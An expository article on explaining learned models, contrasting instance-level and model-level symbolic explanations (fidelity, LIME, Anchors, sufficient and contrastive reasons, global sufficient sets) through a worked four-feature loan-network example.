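# Instance-level and model-level explanations of learned models, and what symbolic explanations reveal about a model's structure

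## Explaining one output and explaining the whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that develops ways to make the outputs of learned models understandable to people. A learned model is a function that a computer has derived from examples, without a programmer writing out its steps. The most accurate learned models are often neural networks, which can consist of billions or trillions of numbers. A person can learn almost nothing by reading these numbers about why a model rejected a loan application or flagged a scan.

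Researchers explain learned models at two levels. An instance-level explanation gives the reason for one output on one input, while a model-level explanation describes how the model treats inputs in general. Either kind can be symbolic, meaning that it is made of discrete statements with defined meanings and rules for combining them, such as rules, logical formulas, decision trees, automata or programs. People can read these statements, check them and draw conclusions from them. However, the statements may not describe what goes on inside the model, and it is harder to determine how far they do.

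### Models, features and hidden units

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup for learning from examples in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. The training data are pairs of an instance x, such as a patient's record, and a label y, such as a diagnosis. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to produce a function f, which should give the right label for new instances too. If the labels come from a finite list, the task is classification and f is a classifier. Features are the properties that describe an instance, such as a patient's lung capacity and the carbon monoxide in their breath. An explanation in terms of features is only as readable as the features themselves. A doctor can interpret lung capacity, but the brightness of a single pixel means little until somebody groups pixels into shapes.

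A neural network computes its function in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum, for instance 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The units between input and output are called hidden units. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary network nobody decides in advance what each hidden unit will represent.

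Suppose that a bank uses a network with four yes/no features to decide on loans:

- a: the applicant has a sufficient income
- b: the applicant has a clean credit record
- c: somebody guarantees the loan
- d: the applicant's postcode lies in a certain district

The network approves an applicant exactly when a and (b or c) holds. Four yes/no features allow 16 possible applicants. The network approves six of them, and the postcode never affects the decision. People want explanations of real networks because nobody has the formula beforehand. Here the formula is known, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

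Most methods for explaining neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, contrasts them with self-explanatory models, which include a component that generates explanations and is usually trained together with the rest of the model. She also distinguishes black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which also use its architecture. Black-box methods apply more widely, but Camburu warns that they can pick up correlations between inputs and outputs that do not reflect the model's inner workings.

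### The two levels and their names

Terminology varies between branches of the field. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) uses "local explanation" and "instance explanation" for an explanation of one output, and "global explanation" and "model explanation" for an explanation of the whole model. Local explanations are also called "instance-wise", "example-level" or "decision-level".

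"Instance-level" and "model-level" are the standard terms for explanations of graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. A typical input is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Yuan, Yu and colleagues organized their 2020 survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, around the two terms, and 2026 papers such as *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* still use the same division. *GCFX* (2026) combines these terms with "local" and "global", referring to "local instance-level" and "global model-level" explanations.

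Graph networks also show how differently the two levels can work in practice. Take a network that predicts the effects of a drug from its molecule. An instance-level method starts from one molecule and marks the atoms and bonds that mattered most for its prediction. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, which they present as the first model-level method for such networks, start from no molecule at all. They choose a class c and look for the graph G* to which the network f gives the highest probability of belonging to c:

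G* = argmax over G of P(f(G) = c)

A second network builds the graph edge by edge. It receives a reward when the class probability rises, and a further reward for following rules such as the limit on how many bonds an atom can form. The finished graph is a pattern that the trained network associates with the class. With instance-level explanations, an expert must examine many cases before trusting the model. A model-level pattern takes less checking but is less precise, and according to the 2020 survey, it may not match any real-world graph.

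### One tree for both levels

A symbolic explanation, such as a rule, states that if certain conditions hold, the model gives a certain output. The marked atoms and the generated graph are not yet symbolic explanations, because a person still has to put into words what they show. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning and found that rule sets and decision trees are still the most common form of explanation.

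A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a branch ends in an output. One tree for the loan network asks first about income, then about the credit record, then about a guarantor. It has four paths from the first question to an output:

| Path through the tree | Output | Applicants covered (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| no sufficient income | refuse | 8 |
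| sufficient income, clean record | approve | 4 |
| sufficient income, no clean record, guarantor | approve | 2 |
| sufficient income, no clean record, no guarantor | refuse | 2 |

An applicant with a sufficient income and a clean record follows the second path, which is an instance-level explanation of the approval. All four paths together are a model-level explanation, because every possible applicant follows exactly one of them. Guidotti and colleagues say the same of rule models in general, where a single rule is a local explanation and the whole set is a global one. They add that the difference between the two is a matter of degree. For example, the first path in the table is only one rule, but it determines the outcome for half of all applicants.

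A path can also include features that the output doesn't depend on. The third path includes the lack of a clean record, even though income and a guarantor are enough for approval. A minimal set of features that guarantees the output is called a sufficient reason.

A symbolic explanation can still be hard to understand. According to Stan and colleagues, how well people understand it depends partly on the number of conditions, the length of the rules, the depth of the tree and whether the terms mean anything to the reader. One of their toy examples illustrates the difficulty, perhaps unintentionally. The program adds two points for fever and one for cough, and answers yes if the score reaches two. Cough never changes the answer, so the program is equivalent to "yes if there is fever", but a reader can easily miss that.

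### Fidelity

Few explanations of a real network match it on every input, so researchers need a measure of how closely the two agree. The usual one is fidelity. Let f be the model, let e be an explanation that also assigns an output to each input, and let D be a distribution that states how often each input x occurs. Then

fidelity(e, f) = P(e(x) = f(x)), for x drawn from D

On a finite list of inputs, this is the share on which e and f give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses one minus this share to measure how badly a selected part of a network reproduces the whole.

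One possible explanation of the loan network is the rule "approve if the applicant has a sufficient income and a clean record, otherwise refuse". It gives the wrong output for the two applicants who have the income and a guarantor but no clean record. If all 16 applicants are equally common, its fidelity is 14/16, or 87.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule "refuse everybody" already reaches 10/16, or 62.5%. A fidelity score also means little without the distribution it was measured on, because it changes with the mix of applicants. At a bank where 30% of applicants have an income and a guarantor but no clean record, the fidelity of the same rule drops to 70%.

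Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model's outputs, not the true outcomes. If the network rejects loan applicants who would have repaid, a faithful explanation reproduces those rejections.

### Same table, different insides

The phrase "how the model works" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Here are two networks that both approve exactly when a and (b or c) holds. Each has four inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the postcode has a weight of zero in both.

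In network A, one hidden unit computes "b or c": it adds the two inputs and passes on 1 if the sum is at least 1. The other hidden unit copies a. The output unit approves if both hidden units are at 1. In network B, one hidden unit computes "a and b", and the other computes "a and c"; each passes on 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The output unit approves if at least one hidden unit is at 1. Four applicants show the difference:

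| a, b, c | A: "b or c" | A: copy of a | B: "a and b" | B: "a and c" | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

In the first two rows, the hidden units of network A hold the same values, so after its hidden layer A cannot distinguish an applicant with a clean record from one with a guarantor. Network B represents the two applicants differently until its last step.

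A behavioural account is a model-level explanation that reproduces the model's outputs for given inputs without specifying how the model computes them. In a structural account, the intermediate steps correspond to steps inside the model. The formulas "a and (b or c)" and "(a and b) or (a and c)" are logically equivalent, and both are perfect behavioural accounts of both networks, with a fidelity of 1 under any distribution. However, the first is a structural account only of A, and the second only of B. The decision tree above is also a perfect behavioural account of both networks, but it is a structural account of neither, because neither network checks income first and then the credit record.

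No number of test applications can distinguish A from B, because sixteen queries yield each model's complete table and the two tables are identical. A behavioural account therefore needs only black-box access, while a structural account requires looking inside the model. A structural account also needs a mapping that assigns the steps of the algorithm to parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues call the algorithm the "what" of a mechanistic explanation and the mapping the "where". One exact standard for the mapping, *causal abstraction*, requires that changing a step of the algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

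The difference matters if the bank decides that guarantors should no longer count. In network B, an engineer can hold the unit for "a and c" at 0, and the network then approves exactly the applicants with an income and a clean record. In network A, holding either hidden unit at 0 makes the network refuse everybody, so the engineer has to cut the connection from c. An engineer who knew only the input-output table could not have planned either change.

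One table can have many more than two formulas. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using only "and", "or" and "not" nested at most three deep. Inspecting the network does not always settle which formula it uses. In one small network trained on this function, they tested two rival algorithms and found that both matched perfectly by the criterion then in use.

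The literature often overlooks this distinction. Stan and colleagues define the extraction of symbolic knowledge as a procedure that leaves the network unchanged and returns a symbolic object. The object's *predictive behaviour* must approximate the network's on a target distribution, and the object must have an explicit meaning that people can interpret. This definition concerns only behaviour. Camburu, however, writes that global explainers explain the "high-level inner workings" of a model, and gives the example of a decision tree distilled from a network (trained to imitate it). The tree's imitation of the network's outputs is evidence about the network's behaviour, but it would take further evidence to show that the network works like the tree.

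Research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, aims for the structural kind of explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to follow the computation step by step, as a continuous causal chain. It also uses the term "model-level", but to distinguish the neural network from the larger system around it, so an explanation of a single output can be "model-level" in that sense.

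### What people take from an explanation

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, object to both labels. They start from a finding in cognitive science that people use explanations to generalise and predict. Someone who learns why a model gave one output forms a hypothesis about the model and applies it to the next case. Calling the explanation "decision-level" may therefore mislead, because the person who receives it takes it to be about other decisions too.

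For example, an applicant might be told that the loan network approved her because she has a sufficient income and a clean record. She will correctly expect it to approve her neighbour, who also has both. She may also expect it to refuse her brother, who has the income and a guarantor but an old default on his record, when it would approve him. Mohseni and colleagues likewise report research in which users formed a picture of a whole algorithm from explanations of several single cases.

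Jacovi and co-authors are right about what people do with explanations, but the distinction still holds if "level" refers to what an explanation states rather than what readers infer from it. An instance-level explanation is true or false of one output. Any conclusion about other inputs needs further support, and explanations differ in how much they provide. The rule "if income and clean record, then approve" specifies which inputs it covers. If it holds without exception, it determines the output for four applicants and implies nothing about the other twelve, including the brother. An explanation that only highlights part of an input doesn't specify which other inputs it covers. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and part of the text is marked as the reason. One reader may suppose that the nationality of the cuisine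 matters, and another that the type of food does. They will make different predictions about the next review, and they can't determine from the marking who is right. The objection is strongest against explanations of this kind and weakest against exact rules.

Their complaint about "model-level" is that the term covers two subjects. It can refer to the model itself as the product of its training, for example when researchers work out what each component of a network does. The natural comparison is then with a different model. It can also refer to the model's overall behaviour across many inputs, for example when researchers show that a model scores well by relying on a misleading shortcut in the data. The natural comparison is then with the same model on different inputs. Separating structural from behavioural accounts removes most of this ambiguity. A structural account of a network is informative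 because the network might have been different, whereas a behavioural account informs people about applicants they have not yet seen.

A model-level explanation can also be used to explain single outputs. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to another model's outputs in order to explain that model. A model-level surrogate gives an output for every input, so it implies an explanation of every instance, as Camburu points out, though she adds that these explanations may not always be accurate. For example, the rule "approve if income and clean record" implies a refusal for the brother, but the network approves him, so the rule explains a refusal that did not happen. Such errors at least lower the fidelity score.

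Other errors in a surrogate do not lower its fidelity. Suppose that at one branch of the bank the applicants with a guarantor are exactly those who live in the postcode district, so that c and d always agree. A surrogate fitted to that branch's decisions could be "approve if income and (clean record or postcode)". Its fidelity on the branch's applicants is 1. Yet for each applicant who got the loan because of a guarantor, it gives the postcode as the reason, although the network gives the postcode no weight. An auditor relying on the surrogate would conclude that the bank lends by postcode, and would find no decision in the branch's files to contradict this.

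## Rules and conditions that explain one output

To explain one output, a surrogate only has to match the model on inputs similar to the one that produced it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in its method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME produces numerical weights rather than symbolic statements, and its weaknesses prompted much of the interest in rules.

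Suppose an applicant to the loan network has a sufficient income, a clean record and a guarantor, and lives in the postcode district, so all four of her features are 1. The network approves her. The methods below explain this approval in different ways.

### LIME

LIME first describes the input in parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then takes three steps:

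1. It switches off randomly chosen parts to make many variants of the input, and records the model's output f(z) for each variant z.
2. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ determines how fast the weight shrinks.
3. It fits a linear model g, with only a few non-zero coefficients, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

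The coefficients of g are the explanation. For the loan applicant, the variants are the 16 possible applicants. If σ is so large that all 16 count equally, the best linear fit is

g = −0.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c

This correctly gives the postcode no weight and income the most. It does not show that an applicant with an income needs only a clean record or a guarantor to be approved. An applicant with an income but neither of these scores 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval, although the network always refuses such applicants. If σ is very small, only applicants who differ from ours in a single feature matter. Of these single changes, only removing her income alters the decision, so LIME gives income a coefficient of 1 and everything else 0. Each set of coefficients is the best fit for its σ, and nothing in the network determines which σ is right.

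The choice of σ matters a great deal on real models. LIME's default σ is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too wide to be truly local. They measured the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between the surrogate's output and the model's predicted probability. For a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on wine data, the gap was 0.041 when σ was 0.1 and 0.376 at the default. Their method, which samples only near the input and fits a line with bends in it, reduced LIME's error by 64.8% on average.

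LIME is also unstable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports that small changes in the random sampling can change the explanation significantly. The paper lists 13 earlier variants, many of which aim to make LIME more faithful or more stable.

Even rough weights can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

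### Anchors

Someone who reads LIME's weights can't tell which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the weights with an if-then rule that states its own conditions. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and almost guarantees the model's output. Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x, given a distribution D over variants of x:

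precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), for z drawn from D among the variants that satisfy A

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A), for z drawn from D

An anchor needs a precision of at least τ, which the 2018 paper sets at 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the highest coverage is best. Here are some candidates for the loan applicant, with all 16 inputs equally likely:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
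|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 3/8 | 1 |
| a | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| a and b | 1 | 1/4 |
| a and c | 1 | 1/4 |
| a and d | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| a and b and c and d | 1 | 1/16 |

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition per round. In the first round, "a" has the highest precision, 3/4, which is not enough. In the second round, "a and b" and "a and c" both reach 1. Coverage can only fall as the rule grows, so the rule turns from a "general" into a "specific" explanation, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes it.

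For a real model nobody can fill in such a table, so the algorithm estimates each rule's precision from samples. It treats the candidate rules like slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each rule's precision, and samples from the best rule so far and the runner-up until the best is clearly ahead or the two are nearly tied. It carries the ten best rules into the next round, so that one bad early choice does not spoil the result. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the input is also an anchor, though a useless one. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

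For one model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, an anchor for "re-arrested" included the conditions "male" and "black". For another model, which answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The model gave this answer even when the question was about the floor.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs on new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. For a model that predicts people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68.3% for students who had seen one LIME explanation. But the anchor group made predictions for only 43.1% of the cases, compared with 89.2% for the LIME group, so they had mostly learned when not to guess. After a second explanation, anchors no longer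 had an advantage in precision on this model (87.4% against 89.9% for LIME). On a model that predicts rearrests, the two methods were level at about 98% after one explanation, but anchors were well ahead after two (95.8% against 72.9%).

Researchers who work with formal logic object that methods of this kind guarantee nothing. Marques-Silva (2024), in *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability*, asks whether anyone can trust them in high-risk or safety-critical uses. Anchors has a guarantee, but it is statistical and holds only for the chosen distribution. Suppose that 96% of a bank's applicants with a sufficient income also have a clean record or a guarantor. The rule "a" then has a precision of 0.96 and counts as an anchor, although income alone is not enough. This is adequate for someone who wants to know what usually happens at this bank, but not for an auditor who wants to know what the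 network will always do.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason does away with the distribution. A set S of features is sufficient for the output on x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S

A sufficient reason corresponds to a rule whose precision is 1 under every distribution. It is minimal if removing any one feature breaks this guarantee. Logicians call such a minimal rule a prime implicant. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that being a prime implicant is a global property of the classifier. For example, "Income and a clean record guarantee approval" is a fact about the whole loan network, and it explains this approval because the applicant has both.

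Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find such reasons by greedy deletion. The algorithm starts with all features fixed at their values and tries to release them one at a time. For each attempt it calls a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution. The solver searches for a counterexample: an input that agrees with x on the features still fixed but gets a different output. If there is none, the algorithm deletes the feature for good. If there is one, the feature stays. Here is the run for the loan applicant in the order d, c, b, a:

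| Feature to delete | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | a, b, c | none | delete d |
| c | a, b | none | delete c |
| b | a | income, but no clean record and no guarantor | keep b |
| a | b | clean record, but no income | keep a |

The answer is {a, b}. If the same algorithm checks the features in the order d, b, c, a, it returns {a, c}. One pass is enough, because a feature that was necessary while many others were fixed is still necessary when fewer are. The checks have to run one after another. When b and c are each tested with every other feature fixed, both look superfluous, but deleting both leaves only the income and the postcode, which do not guarantee approval. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general obstacle to testing features in parallel.

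A neural network must be translated into constraints before the solver can check it. In the networks that Ignatiev and co-authors used, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum s and outputs y = max(s, 0). They write this as s = y − r, where neither y nor r can be negative, and add a yes/no variable that forces one of the two to be 0. To test a deletion, they add constraints that hold the fixed features at their values and require a different output. Each hidden unit adds a two-way choice, so k units allow up to 2^k combinations. The solver must rule out all of them to confirm a deletion, though it can often rule out many at once.

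A minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, two features together form a minimal reason, but a third feature is enough by itself. Finding the smallest reason takes much longer. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, Ignatiev and colleagues needed nearly 50 times as long to find the smallest reasons, which averaged 9.4 features, as to find minimal ones, which averaged 11.4.

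The solver needs the network's weights to find sufficient reasons, but the reasons depend only on which output the network gives for each input. The two loan networks described earlier, A and B, have different hidden units but exactly the same sufficient reasons. An explanation computed from a model's weights therefore doesn't necessarily describe the model's internal structure.

### Contrastive reasons

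A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the output. The approved applicant has two minimal ones, {a} and {b, c}. She would be refused if she lost her income, or if she lost both her clean record and her guarantor.

Each minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and removing any of its features would break this property. In this example, only {a, b} and {a, c} meet both conditions. Marques-Silva notes that the same holds with the two kinds of reason swapped, so an algorithm that has all the reasons of one kind can compute all those of the other without calling the solver again.

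Contrastive reasons are often more useful than sufficient reasons to people the network has refused. Suppose an applicant has an income but no clean record and no guarantor. The only minimal sufficient reason for her refusal is that she lacks both. Her contrastive reasons are {b} and {c}, so finding a guarantor would be enough to get her approved. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses "contrastive explanation" more concretely, to mean an input similar to the original that gets a different output. For her, this would be the same application with a guarantor added.

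### Impossible inputs, competing reasons and narrow rules

A sufficient reason must guarantee the output for every input that matches it, including inputs that never occur. Suppose the bank only accepts applications from people who have a clean record or a guarantor. Income then determines the decision for every real applicant, but {a} is still not a sufficient reason, because the network would refuse someone with neither. The problem is worse with images, since almost all combinations of pixel values are noise. Ignatiev and co-authors trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart in images of 784 pixels. The minimal reasons for the networks' outputs contained 64% of the pixels on average, partly because the guarantee has to hold for every setting of the other pixels, including settings that no handwriting would produce.

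Boumazouza and colleagues narrow the guarantee by requiring it only for inputs close to x, such as those in which no feature differs from its value in x by more than a small amount ε. State and colleagues let users narrow it by adding what they know about the world as constraints. In the loan example, adding b + c ≥ 1 would make {a} sufficient. Their tool works on decision trees, so it needs a surrogate tree to explain another kind of model, and its conclusions apply to that model only to the extent that the tree is faithful to it.

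Both remedies give shorter reasons with weaker guarantees. They also depend on a choice of ε or on constraints that may not hold for future applicants. The unrestricted definition is still useful for safety, because an attacker can submit inputs that would never arise naturally.

A second objection is that one output can have several correct explanations. For the handwritten digits, the deletion algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, deleting the upper part of the image and keeping the lower part. Ignatiev and co-authors call this "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but admit that it may give users no useful hint about why the network chose that digit. Other orders produced different explanations for the same image. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it should start with the unimportant features, which the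 explanation is supposed to identify. Retraining also changes the explanation. When Ignatiev and co-authors trained four networks on the same voting records from the US Congress, the explanation for classifying one member as a Republican differed for each network, consisting of three to five of the 16 votes.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) treats the alternatives as different ways to justify the same prediction. On this view, the remedy is to list more than one. Seeing both {a, b} and {a, c} shows that income is necessary and that the other two features are interchangeable. Listing the reasons works for four features, but with hundreds of pixels there can be far too many, so someone has to select which to show. A bank, for example, could use the deletion order to control whether applicants learn that having a guarantor matters.

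Anchors and sufficient reasons can both apply to very few inputs. The reason {a, b} determines the outcome for only four of the 16 applicants. One anchor in the 2018 paper explains a model's prediction, made with a probability of 57%, that a man earned more than $50,000 a year. The rule uses nine of his 12 features, including his race, age group and country, so it applies to few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that a long rule at least shows that the input lies near the model's decision boundary, but they concede that it shows little else. A set of well-chosen anchors can cover more inputs than a single one, but choosing such a set is already an attempt to explain the whole model.

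A rule can also cover more cases if it does not have to fix each feature at a single value. In an example from *REASONX*, a decision tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the number of degrees a heater adds. For a room at −10 °C and a heater that adds 20, a conventional sufficient reason has to fix both numbers. The rule "the sum is between 0 and 100" explains the same output and covers infinitely many other cases.

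### How large a network the solvers can handle

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 units, and each explanation of a digit took about 53 seconds. Solvers have since improved, but most recent progress has come from giving them easier problems.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs the search on a reduced version of the network. The reduction ensures that any reason sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original, though it may include unnecessary features. The algorithm then enlarges the reduced network step by step, removing features from the reason until it is minimal for the original too.

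*FAME* replaces the exact check with a conservative estimate. For each rival class, it calculates an upper limit on how far that class's score could exceed the current class's score if a group of features were free to vary near x. Each feature adds a known worst-case amount to this limit. If the total is at or below zero for every rival, the algorithm can delete the whole group from the explanation at once, without a deletion order. The explanation may therefore keep features that an exact check would have deleted. Boumazouza and colleagues used this method to compute the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each, where exact methods are intractable.

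*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of two-way choices. A hidden unit of the form max(s, 0) is active on the given input if s is above 0 and inactive otherwise. The method can fix some or all units in the state they have on that input, which removes the choice. To keep the explanation correct, it adds the condition that these units stay in that state. The tests covered fully connected networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units and up to 3,072 inputs, and allowed 10 to 15 minutes for each explanation of an image. An earlier method that translates the whole network directly timed out on every input once a network had four layers. Fixing every unit also led to timeouts on some of the deeper image networks. Fixing only the units that have the same state on the input and on a similar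 input of another class was usually the fastest or second-fastest approach.

These explanations can relate features to one another, as the water rule does, and they cover larger regions than explanations from the rival tool VeriX. But they can take up megabytes, so people need further software to understand them.

Unlike an ordinary sufficient reason, an explanation that fixes every unit can depend on how the network computes its output. The two loan networks give different explanations for the approved applicant. In network A, the hidden units "b or c" and "copy of a" are both at 1, and keeping them there gives the condition "a and (b or c)", which covers all six approvals. In network B, the hidden units "a and b" and "a and c" are both at 1, and keeping them there gives "a and b and c", which covers only two. Explanations of a single output do not usually carry information about a model's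 structure in this way.

A network with fourteen layers of 50 units has 700 hidden units and fewer than 200,000 weights, while current language models have billions of weights or more. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that the checks behind provably minimal reasons "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". It addresses this by restricting the type of model to neural additive models, which give each feature its own small network and add up the results. The solver can so examine the small networks one by one, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

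### One output as a sum of AND terms

Methods that only perturb the input still work on models far too large for a solver, and some of them yield formulas. One approach breaks a single output down into contributions from groups of features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present and all others are set to 0. The effect of a group is whatever its smaller groups do not already account for:

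I(S) = v(S) − the sum of I(T) over all smaller groups T inside S

In the loan network no single feature leads to approval, so all single effects are 0. The groups {a, b} and {a, c} each have an effect of 1, and {b, c} has none. With all three features present the output is 1, but the two pairs already add up to 2, so the effect of {a, b, c} is −1. The result is

f = ab + ac − abc

Each term is a logical AND with a number attached, and the number is added to the sum only if all the term's features are present. For the approved applicant, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The sum also gives the right output when any of her features are missing.

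Such a formula always exists, because n features have 2^n combinations and the formula can use up to 2^n terms to reproduce the model's outputs on them. Its existence therefore means little unless a few terms are enough. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested whether a few terms are enough for image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes and language models with up to 14 billion weights. They also allowed OR terms, which count if at least one feature of the group is present, and accepted a small error. They selected nine or ten parts of each input, such as words or image patches, and ran the model on every combination of them.

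An input divided into ten parts has 2,048 possible terms, but on average only 10.2 to 79.1 of them had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 strongest terms reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of noticeable terms if the model's confidence, on average, rises as more parts become visible and does so smoothly. Most of the inputs they examined met both conditions.

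This is good evidence that short formulas can describe how an output depends on ten chosen parts of an input, but weaker evidence about the input as a whole. In the image experiments, for example, the parts were the ten patches with the strongest activation, and everything else stayed visible.

Many terms recur from one input to the next. For a network that recognises eyeglasses, one experiment used 50 photographs of faces, each divided into nine parts such as nose, mouth and left eye. The 100 most frequent terms made up 83.0% of the noticeable terms in an average photograph. For 3D models of motorbikes, the share was 68.7%. Nine parts allow 1,024 possible terms, so 100 terms picked at random would cover only about a tenth. Taken together, explanations of single outputs therefore begin to describe how the model treats a whole category.

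Pairs of language models also shared many terms when they processed the same prompt, especially terms with only one or two words or phrases. Zhang and co-authors suggest that such terms may be more fundamental than individual neurons, which do not carry over between models in this way. However, loan networks A and B have the same expansion, ab + ac − abc, although they work differently inside, so shared terms show only that two models respond alike when parts of the input are missing. Another three-term formula, a + (b or c) − (a or b or c), uses OR terms and gives the same output for every applicant. No test on the outputs can show which formula is closer to what the network does.

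## The same questions asked of the whole model, and what each costs to compute

Sufficient and contrastive reasons explain one output, but similar definitions work for a whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set S of features a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every input:

f(x′) = f(x) for every pair of inputs x and x′ that agree on S

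Once the values of the features in S are known, the other features then make no difference. In the loan network, {a, b, c} is globally sufficient because the postcode never affects the decision. The set {a, b} is not globally sufficient, because two applicants can agree on a and b, both having an income and no clean record, and still get different decisions if only one of them has a guarantor.

A feature is globally redundant if changing it never alters the output for any input, as with the postcode. Bassan and co-authors connect redundancy with protected features, such as age and gender, which a model should not use. A proof that the postcode is redundant covers every possible applicant, which a sample of past decisions can't do.

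### Why there is only one minimal set

Globally sufficient sets are closely related to the contrastive reasons of individual inputs. According to a duality theorem in the 2024 paper, a smallest globally sufficient set is a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. Here are the minimal contrastive reasons in the loan network, leaving out the postcode:

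| Applicant (a, b, c) | Output | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | approve | {a}, {b, c} |
| 1, 1, 0 | approve | {a}, {b} |
| 1, 0, 1 | approve | {a}, {c} |
| 1, 0, 0 | refuse | {b}, {c} |
| 0, with b or c or both | refuse | {a} |
| 0, 0, 0 | refuse | {a, b}, {a, c} |

Since {a}, {b} and {c} each appear on their own, a set that meets all of them must contain all three features. The set {a, b, c} also meets all the larger reasons, so it is the answer.

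Single features appear in the table because every contrastive reason contains a feature that is a contrastive reason on its own for some input. If changing a group of features alters an output, then making the changes one at a time must alter it at some step, and the feature changed at that step is by itself a contrastive reason for the input reached just before. A globally sufficient set must include all such features and needs no others, so there is exactly one minimal set. Bassan and colleagues prove this uniqueness theorem differently, by showing that the features shared by any two globally sufficient sets are also globally sufficient. They illustrate the duality with a model whose contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and whose smallest globally sufficient set is {2, 4}, but no model can have that list of contrastive reasons, because it contains no single features.

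A single input, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a model has 20 binary features and outputs 1 if at least ten of them are 1. For the input in which all 20 are 1, any ten features form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. The model as a whole has only one minimal globally sufficient set, which contains all 20 features.

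Minimal global contrastive reasons, however, need not be unique. A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the output, whatever the input. In the loan network, {a, b} and {a, c} are both minimal. For example, changing only the income and the credit record can reverse any decision the network makes.

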